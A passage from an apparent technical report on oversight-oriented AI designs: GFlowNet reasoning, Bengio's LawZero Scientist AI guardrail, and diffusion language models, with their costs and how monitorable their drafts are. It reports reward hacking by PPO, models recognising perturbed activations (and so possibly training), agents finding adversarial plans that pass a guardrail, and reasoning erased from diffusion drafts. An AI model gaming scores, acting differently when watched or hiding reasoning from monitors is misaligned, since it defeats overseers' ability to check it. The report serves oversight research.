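The remaining two tests measured GPT-J's accuracy. In one, the model classified sentences about films as subjective or objective. In the other, it solved addition and subtraction problems using a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time, so it had to plan the steps. The training problems had three or four numbers.

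| Task | Prompting with examples | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity, 10 labelled examples | 61.3% | 64.3% | Not tested | 71.4% |
| Subjectivity, 20 labelled examples | 61.8% | 69.1% | Not tested | 81.1% |
| Subjectivity, 50 labelled examples | 65.8% | 89.7% | Not tested | 87.7% |
| Arithmetic, 3 numbers | 35.5% | 72.1% | 30.6% | 95.2% |
| Arithmetic, 4 numbers | 21.0% | 19.6% | 13.7% | 75.4% |
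| Arithmetic, 5 numbers | 10.5% | 12.8% | 5.6% | 40.7% |

GFlowNet training helped most when labelled examples were scarce, and its advantage on the subjectivity task had disappeared by the time there were 50 examples. Part of this advantage may come from extra computation, because the model generated ten explanations for each text and took a majority vote on the answer. In arithmetic, the model could also learn from 1,000 problems that came with answers but no worked steps.

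The PPO result matters for oversight because PPO found reasoning that the original model scored highly but that used the calculator incorrectly. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to a score that did not separate good reasoning from bad. The GFlowNet did much better, they argue, because it matched the whole distribution instead of concentrating on a few high-scoring chains.

These experiments measure whether sampled explanations help a model reach the right answer, not whether the explanations are true. The score favours reasoning to which the original language model assigns a high probability of appearing with the answer. Hu and colleagues say that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, so it does not fix hallucination or miscalibration. Only the random-number test compared samples directly with a known distribution, and that distribution is far simpler than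 a posterior over explanations.

### What LawZero has published and built

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to develop the Scientist AI. The plan has a short-term and a long-term version. In the short term, developers would fine-tune an existing language model into a guardrail that writes short explanations, so an autoregressive model would generate the latent variables, as in the GFlowNet experiments.

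The long-term version would be trained from scratch, to avoid inheriting the human drives that a language model may learn by imitating text. Bengio and colleagues expect to use the same architectures as today's language models, with different training data and a different objective. They argue that the system need not lose capability, because one can in principle recover next-token predictions from its probabilities. They have not tested this, and they do not estimate how much more compute the approach would need. Developers would have to give up their existing pretrained models and contextualise an enormous amount of text. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for contextualising text but gives no complete algorithm.

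The paper is theoretical, but LawZero has also published measurements on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's activations during one sentence, by masking some of them or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence was affected. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to distinguish masking from noise.

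Developers have used such masking during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could recognise from its activations that it is being trained. This matters for oversight because such a model could behave differently in training and in use. But the experiment does not test the Scientist AI's explanations or probabilities. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

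### Accuracy where data are scarce

A guardrail is most valuable for events with few precedents, where its probabilities are hardest to check. With so few cases to learn from, even an exact posterior depends heavily on its assumptions and may be a poor guide. Suppose nobody knows how often suppliers exaggerate, and the true chance that a supplier of a substandard valve makes the claim is 80% rather than the assumed 30%. Using the true figure lowers the probability that the claim is true from 82% to 63% and doubles the risk of a burst to 19%. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the posterior and leave open whether the data are sufficient to reveal the relevant hazards.

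The network may also be far from the exact posterior. The 2026 paper calls a predictor cautious if it rarely gives near-certain answers where the posterior is less certain, for example a probability above 95% where the posterior probability is below 90%. It proves that such overconfidence becomes rarer with training. But the proof assumes that the network approaches the posterior on nearly all the questions it will receive, which is most of what an overseer would want to establish. The paper acknowledges that after any finite amount of training, the network may still be overconfident on some questions.

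The safety argument does not cover adversarial questions, which an agent could find while looking for a plan that passes the guardrail. The 2025 proposal suggests using wider safety margins, spending more computation on difficult cases, and rejecting questions whose premises are extremely improbable.

A sampler can also miss an explanation. Bengio and colleagues compare training to searching for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, because the system learns an explanation's score only by trying it. If training never tries the explanation that makes an action dangerous, the loss can still be small for every explanation it did try. The researchers suggest including all the theories that human scientists have already proposed. This would prevent the system from overlooking known explanations, but they acknowledge that it cannot guarantee the system finds new ones.

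### Whether a latent statement means what it says

A latent variable named "the valve withstands 200 bar" may not track that fact. To link the name to the fact, Bengio and colleagues rely on compression, meaning that training should favour the simplest account of all the data. One fact about the valve can explain many people's statements, and the researchers argue that a latent with some other, hidden meaning would fit the data less well.

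Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, gives a reason to doubt that the latents that best explain a set of statements will represent the truth. When small transformers learned from contradictory data, their preference for correct answers depended on how compressible the errors were, not on truth. Random errors are hard to compress, but a consistent error may be as easy to compress as the truth. If every supplier tests valves only at room temperature, a latent that means "passes the suppliers' test" explains their statements as well as one that means "withstands 200 bar in use". Krestnikov studied ordinary language models without contextualised data, but contextualisation would not remove the ambiguity in the valve example.

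Bengio and colleagues reply that the latent must also fit measurements, proofs, translations and contradictory reports. For instance, records of valves bursting in hot plants would distinguish the two meanings. Where such evidence is missing, the system should remain uncertain. They treat this as an assumption to test. They suggest checking whether answers stay the same when someone rewords or translates a statement, and whether the system can tell a fact from a report that someone asserted it.

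The explanation may also leave out something that influenced the answer. The Predictor can answer without any explanation, so an overseer who needs reasons would have to require the slower method of averaging over the Explainer's statements. The answer then depends on the probabilities of those statements, which makes an invented justification harder to sustain than in a chain of thought. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network may contain knowledge that never appears in any statement.

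Ordinary language models also represent truth to some extent. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues used a one-layer model to show how activations can come to separate true statements from false ones. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so recognising them helps the model predict later text. An overseer could use a probe to read this separation from the activations. But Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found that context changes these representations, especially when the context conflicts with what the model has learned. A probe may therefore need testing in each new context.

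Bengio and colleagues suggest a fair comparison in which researchers would fine-tune a pretrained language model with the Scientist AI objective on contextualised data, then test its safety and accuracy against those of ordinary models. Adding a truth probe on the original model would show whether the new objective improves on existing tools.

### Whether a predictor without goals stays that way

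The design depends on never rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out some ordinary practices, such as keeping whichever version is most accurate after release, which could favour versions whose forecasts made the world easier to predict. Under the proposed rule, a company would choose between versions using only the fixed training data. Later events could enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

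A network might still acquire goals by accident. The 2026 paper bounds the chance of this with

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of danger, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those underestimates. They have not measured either number. C could be large if networks tend to acquire goals as they become more capable. They reply that a network with a hidden goal would still need the same rare pattern of errors unless its explanations revealed the goal, and that those errors would raise its training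 loss.

The bound does not cover isolated mistakes, so it gives no assurance about a single wrong approval, such as letting the agent run the valve at 180 bar.

Forecasts can also affect the world even when the AI making them has no hidden goal. Suppose customers will withdraw their money if a trusted forecast puts a bank's risk of failure above 50%. The bank has a 90% chance of failing if they withdraw and a 5% chance if they don't. Forecasts of 90% and 5% would both be accurate once published, so accuracy is not enough to choose between them. Under the 2025 proposal, the AI would estimate the probability of failure in an imagined case where nobody sees the forecast, which is 5% here. The 2026 paper instead leaves the choice to a scaffold, the code that calls the Predictor. The scaffold would follow written criteria that people can audit.

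A user could turn the Predictor into part of an agent by repeatedly asking what someone pursuing a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result in the next question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose keeping any goals in the scaffold and having the guardrail check each action. But their safety argument covers only the Predictor, so an overseer would have to test the complete system as carefully as any other agent.

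## Diffusion language models and the cost of leaving the dominant design

Nobody has published results for LeCun's planner or Bengio's Scientist AI at the size of a commercial language model, so how much developers would give up by switching to either is unknown. Diffusion language models, which write by revising many tokens at once, are better evidence of the difficulties of leaving the autoregressive design, because companies have trained them with billions of parameters and sell them. Developers chose them for speed rather than oversight, but they would face many of the same difficulties in switching to a safer design.

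### How a diffusion model writes text

Masked diffusion, the most common kind of diffusion language model, trains a network to restore missing tokens. The training program picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and blanks out each token of a text with probability t. For each blank, the network uses the remaining tokens on both sides to assign a probability to every possible token. Training raises the probabilities of the original tokens.

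To write a new text, the model starts with a row of blanks and repeats three steps:

1. Predict a token for every blank.
2. Keep the predictions it is most confident of.
3. Leave the other positions blank and predict them again, now with more text to go on.

The model chooses the tokens within a step independently, which can cause errors. Suppose a sentence has two blanks at the end and should finish with "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with 50% probability. The model gives "New" and "Los" 50% each for the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each for the second. If it fills both blanks in one step, it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Filling one blank per step avoids this error but is slower.

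DiffusionGemma, the Google DeepMind model that Engels and colleagues studied, starts from random tokens instead of blanks. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026) describes how the model refines a block of 256 tokens in up to 48 steps, about 12 on average. At each step it accepts tokens, starting with the most certain, until their combined uncertainty passes a limit, and it replaces the rest with new random tokens. In the example, it would accept a word for one position and redraw the other, so the next step could make them match. It can still change accepted tokens until the block is finished. Then it fixes the block and starts another, so a long answer is autoregressive from block to block.

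### Drafts as latent variables

A masked diffusion model is a latent-variable model whose hidden variables are partly blanked drafts. Its encoder blanks out text at random and has no learned parameters. An overseer can read the drafts, but they are unfinished answers rather than hidden causes of the answer, such as a tendency to game tests.

The standard training loss is

average over t and blanks of (1/t) · (sum over blanks of −log p(true token | draft))

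Wang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* that this loss is never smaller than −log p(x), so its negative is an ELBO. The ELBO equals the log-probability that the network assigns to the text when it fills in one token at a time, averaged over random orders.

Suppose a two-token text has a probability of 0.4 if the network fills in the left token first and 0.1 if it fills in the right token first. A model that picks the order at random generates this text with probability 0.25. The bound averages the two log-probabilities, which gives −1.61, or a probability of 0.2, so it understates the likelihood. In practice, models usually start with the token they predict with the highest confidence. If that is the left token, the text has a probability of 0.4, twice what the bound suggests.

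Diffusion models are also close relatives of energy-based models. Continuous diffusion adds Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent tokens, and the network in effect learns which direction raises the log-probability of a noisy text fastest. This is also the direction in which the corresponding energy falls fastest, and it does not depend on the partition function, Z. A masked diffusion model only has to normalise its predictions over the vocabulary, separately at each position. Both kinds can revise a whole draft without computing Z, but neither gives an overseer a single energy for the finished answer.

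### How much more training compute diffusion needs

Shen Nie and colleagues (2025) estimated that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues cite later estimates of 20 times for continuous diffusion and 23 times for diffusion with random-token noise. The estimate of 23 comes from *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

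Wang, He and colleagues then trained about 1,700 models to see how much of the gap came from outdated methods. For each design and compute budget, they trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget. They calculated how much compute an autoregressive model would need to reach that loss. The multipliers below are for a budget of 10²⁰ operations.

| Diffusion design | How the researchers scored it | Compute multiplier |
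|---|---|---|
| Whole text at once | Likelihood bound | 17.8 |
| Whole text at once | Exact likelihood | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | Exact likelihood | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, separate encoder | Exact likelihood | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8, separate encoder | Exact likelihood | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4, separate encoder | Exact likelihood | 3.0 |

More than a quarter of the original multiplier came from scoring the same models with a bound. The separate encoder helps because one part of the network can specialise in processing finished text and the other in restoring the current block. The gain from smaller blocks is less encouraging for anyone who wants an alternative to autoregressive models, because a model with one-token blocks would be autoregressive. Much of the multiplier therefore disappears only as the design gets closer to the autoregressive one it was meant to replace.

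The gap persisted in a test with three times the largest budget used in the fit, where the difference in loss was within 2% of the prediction. Even that budget is far smaller than those used to train leading models, and the study used one random seed and one learning rate throughout.

LLaDA, released in 2025, showed that diffusion language models can work at a useful size. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that the eight-billion-parameter model was about as accurate as Meta's LLaMA-3 8B on 15 standard tasks. It also did better than GPT-4 at completing a poem in reverse order, which is awkward for a model trained only from left to right. But LLaDA's developers acknowledge in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) that they could not scale their own autoregressive baseline to the same extent, so the result does not show that diffusion is as efficient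 as autoregression.

Diffusion looks better when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. Wang, He and colleagues cite two studies in which masked diffusion models eventually overtook autoregressive ones when both were trained on the same data many times. This is probably because each pass masks different tokens and so gives the diffusion model new prediction problems, while an autoregressive model gets the same ones. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that, among diffusion models of 25 to 570 million parameters, those using random-token noise scaled best with limited data. The multiplier could therefore fall below one if developers run out of new text before they run out of chips.

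### Quality and speed in 2026

The start-up Inception launched Mercury in February 2025 and describes it in *The Next Step for dLLMs* as the first commercial diffusion language model. Its successor, Mercury 2, can generate reasoning before its answer. Google released DiffusionGemma's weights in June 2026. The DiffusionGemma Team compared these and other systems on competition mathematics (AIME 2026), science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench v6).

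| System | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B (autoregressive) | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
| DiffusionGemma | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash 100B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 |
| Nemotron Diffusion 14B | 40.0 | 47.0 | 28.6 | 49 |
| Mercury 2, high effort | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |

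The speeds are for one user at a time and come from different hardware. LLaDA 2.1, for instance, ran on eight newer chips and DiffusionGemma on a single older chip. Mercury 2's speed is an estimate from its public interface. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* gives Inception's own figure of 1,009 tokens per second.

DiffusionGemma makes the cleanest comparison because its developers converted it from Gemma 4. It scored 19 points lower than Gemma 4 in mathematics, but recovered 15 of those points when it generated one token at a time with the same weights. Most of the loss therefore comes from generating tokens in parallel, not from permanent damage to the model. Mercury 2 beats Gemma 4 in mathematics and programming, but not in science. Inception has not disclosed Mercury 2's size, so we cannot judge its efficiency from these scores.

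Continuous diffusion has also reached a practical size. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Mardani, 2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter model initialized from autoregressive weights is competitive with autoregressive and masked baselines on standard tests. *Towards Training Your Language Flow Model from Scratch* (Rombach, 2026) describes a related model of the same size trained without that initialization. This model matches open diffusion models, and a distilled version runs up to 13 times as fast as the full one.

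### What the drafts show an overseer

An autoregressive model cannot erase a token, so its log is a complete record of what it wrote, whereas a diffusion model can write something, use it and then remove it. Engels and colleagues examined the drafts DiffusionGemma produced while responding to 800 user prompts. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the tokens that the model gave a probability above 3% matched or resembled the final tokens at or near the same position. Most drafts are therefore rough versions of the answer.

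A few drafts contained reasoning that the final text did not. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers and only then replaced it with "Gold". In another, it had to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before explaining why. It first answered 9, then changed the answer to 8 after working through the explanation. The final text gave the correct answer followed by the explanation, with no sign of the change.

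An overseer can recover these steps by saving every draft, or about 12 versions of each block. Engels and colleagues note that monitoring would then take more resources. They also suggest, though nobody has tested it yet, that the extra information could make a diffusion model easier to monitor than an autoregressive one.

The finding that DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 are similarly monitorable has two important limits. First, the answers ran over many blocks, and DiffusionGemma cannot revise a block once it has moved on, so the tests provide little evidence about reasoning hidden within one block. Larger blocks would leave more room for such reasoning. Second, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one test meant to catch actual misbehaviour, so that test could not show whether the monitor would detect it.

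### Guidance

Guidance steers a diffusion model while it refines a draft. With a classifier that estimates whether the finished text will follow a rule, Bayes' rule gives

log p(draft | rule) = log p(draft) + log p(rule | draft) + constant

A bank could train a classifier to estimate, from a noisy draft, the chance that the final reply will contain no account number. Each refinement step would then favour changes that raise this chance. The estimate serves the same purpose as the lookahead value in sequential Monte Carlo. The advantage of diffusion is that the system can still repair the beginning of a block when a problem appears near the end. But the classifier must work at every level of noise, and early drafts may contain little on which to base an estimate.

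Classifier-free guidance needs no classifier. The network predicts each token with and without the instruction, and the system exaggerates the difference:

guided score = (1 + w) · log p(token | draft, instruction) − w · log p(token | draft)

If a token has a probability of 60% with the instruction and 30% without it, and the only alternative has 40% and 70%, guidance with strength w = 1 raises the first token's probability to 84%. Guidance usually requires running the network twice per step. Mardani found this kind of guidance essential for accurate reasoning and code in continuous diffusion models, and its strength also controlled the trade-off between quality and variety.

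That result concerns capability and does not show that guidance keeps account numbers out of replies more reliably than an added energy function with a strict final check. Operators can also use the classifier-free formula with autoregressive models, so only the ability to revise earlier text is specific to diffusion.

### Confidence from a bound

A likelihood bound can rank answers in the wrong order. Wang, He and colleagues avoided the bound with a method called DUEL, which follows the order in which the model would fill in the tokens and multiplies their probabilities to get an exact likelihood. When they used these likelihoods to choose between answers on eight benchmarks, accuracy improved slightly but consistently, by an average of 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points depending on the design.

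Computing the exact score takes a lot of compute for a model that works on the whole text at once. The network has to process a new draft for every token it fills in, so scoring a 1,000-token answer takes about 1,000 passes, compared with one for an autoregressive transformer. The score is also exact only for the filling order that the researchers assumed. DiffusionGemma's sampler accepts several tokens at once and adds fresh noise, so the score would not be the probability that this sampler produces the same answer.

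An overseer can instead sample many answers and count how many agree in meaning, as with an autoregressive model. A diffusion model's fast generation makes this attractive for a single question, but drawing 50 samples at once is equivalent to serving 50 simultaneous requests, and DiffusionGemma's advantage in total speed over Gemma 4 disappears at around 32 requests.

### Turning a compute multiplier into a delay

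If a developer's training compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by gᵗ in t years. A design with multiplier k catches up with today's autoregressive models when gᵗ = k, so

delay in years = ln k / ln g

With the early estimate of k = 16 and an assumed growth of g = 4.5, the delay is 2.77 / 1.50, or about 1.8 years, and the newer multipliers give a shorter delay.

| Multiplier | Delay if compute grows 4.5-fold a year | Delay if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
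|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (whole text) | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 7.8 (blocks of 32) | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 3.0 (blocks of 4) | 0.7 years | 1.2 years |

The growth rates are assumptions, and the choice of rate matters about as much as the choice of diffusion design. When growth is slow, the developer has to wait longer for the same amount of extra compute. The formula also assumes that the multiplier stays the same at larger scales and that better algorithms help both designs equally.

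Converting an existing model takes much less training than starting from scratch. DiffusionGemma's training used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's. If this added 10% to the total compute, k would be 1.1 and the delay about three weeks. But the converted model is less accurate, which the formula leaves out, and it inherits whatever Gemma 4 learned. This route would suit a design that is safer because of how it generates text, but not Bengio's long-term plan, which requires training from scratch.

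### Hardware, post-training and tools

Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, attributes the success of the autoregressive design to a simple task, predicting the next token, that a transformer can learn at every position of a text in parallel. Years of work on chips, software and training methods for this design have since given it a long head start.

A new design can lower serving costs for one customer and raise them for another. When an autoregressive model answers a single user, the chip spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory and little time calculating. DiffusionGemma uses the idle capacity to process 256 tokens together, which takes only 3.2 times as long as processing one. With many users, an autoregressive model can use that capacity by processing their requests together, and DiffusionGemma is then at a disadvantage because it processes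 each token about 12 times. The DiffusionGemma Team had not yet optimised the model for many users, so the number of users at which the autoregressive model becomes more efficient could change, but a company that serves millions of people has less to gain from switching than someone running a model on one machine. The team also had to change the scheduling and attention code in the serving software.

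Post-training needs new methods as well. Reinforcement learning for language models usually adjusts the log-probability of a sampled answer, which an autoregressive model can compute exactly. *Speed Always Wins* (2025) describes a method for diffusion models that estimates this log-probability in one step. DeepMind combined reinforcement learning with training to finish in fewer steps. Before this stage, the model often fell into repetitive loops when limited to 48 steps. Afterwards, it scored 10 points higher on average in science and programming and produced nearly four times as many tokens per pass. The training also made its outputs almost half as long, which left less reasoning for a monitor to read.

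Interpretability tools carry over only partly to diffusion models. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fitted sparse autoencoders to two of these models and found understandable features. This first required deciding whether to collect activations from blanks or from visible tokens, and how to apply a feature across repeated steps. Steering with these features often worked better than it did in comparable autoregressive models. In one pair of models, the combined score for added concept and fluency in the last layer tested was 0.38 for the diffusion model and −0.02 for the autoregressive model. In a middle layer, the autoregressive model did slightly better, at 0.14 against 0.11. Diffusion's advantage may come from its repeated steps, which give an operator more chances to intervene.

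Other tools need more work. Engels and colleagues struggled to get useful results from the logit lens in DiffusionGemma's middle layers. They also list many standard tests that nobody had yet run on the model, including tests of how well it can control its written reasoning and how much it can do without writing out its reasoning. An overseer who adopted DiffusionGemma today would therefore know less about it than about Gemma 4, even if the two models were equally safe.

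### Who would adopt a safer but slower design

Commercial diffusion models were adopted because customers can notice speed. Inception raised $50 million by promising models up to ten times as fast, and Google's announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), advertised text generation up to four times as fast. Developers have also adopted looped models for their performance. A design that only made oversight easier would be adopted less readily, because customers may never see the accidents it prevents.

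Competition limits how much a developer can give up. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows about 2.1-fold (the square root of 4.5) in six months, so a company with a six-month lead loses it by adopting any design with a compute multiplier above 2.1. Even diffusion with blocks of four tokens exceeds that limit. A company could still adopt the design for part of its business, such as advice to hospitals or control of chemical plants, where customers suffer the consequences of errors themselves and may pay to avoid them.

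Liability could give developers a financial reason to adopt safer designs when accidents would harm outsiders. Suppose a safer design costs a developer an extra $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $10 million of damage a year on average, so it is worth adopting. But if the developer would pay only a tenth of the damage, it would save just $1 million a year and have no financial reason to switch. Full liability, or insurance priced according to the risk, would make switching worthwhile for the developer. Liability works less well for accidents so large that the developer would go bankrupt before paying, and insurers would need evidence that the design lowers the risk.

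A rule that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of going first. If all of them had to accept a multiplier of 7.8, each would lose about 1.4 years at the faster growth rate, but none would fall behind the others. Any developers the rule didn't cover would gain that time on the rest, so a large multiplier makes agreement between countries more important.

Such a rule would work better if it required a measured result rather than a particular architecture, since a ban based on DiffusionGemma's architecture alone would not have accounted for how readable its drafts are. Engels and colleagues ask developers to run similar transparency audits on future models that reason in vectors. A regulator could make these audits a condition of release and require developers to keep the drafts for high-risk uses. It could also let an operator meet the standard by changing how a model runs.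 DiffusionGemma can already write one token at a time, which leaves no erased drafts and makes it more accurate but slows it to about a seventh of its usual speed.
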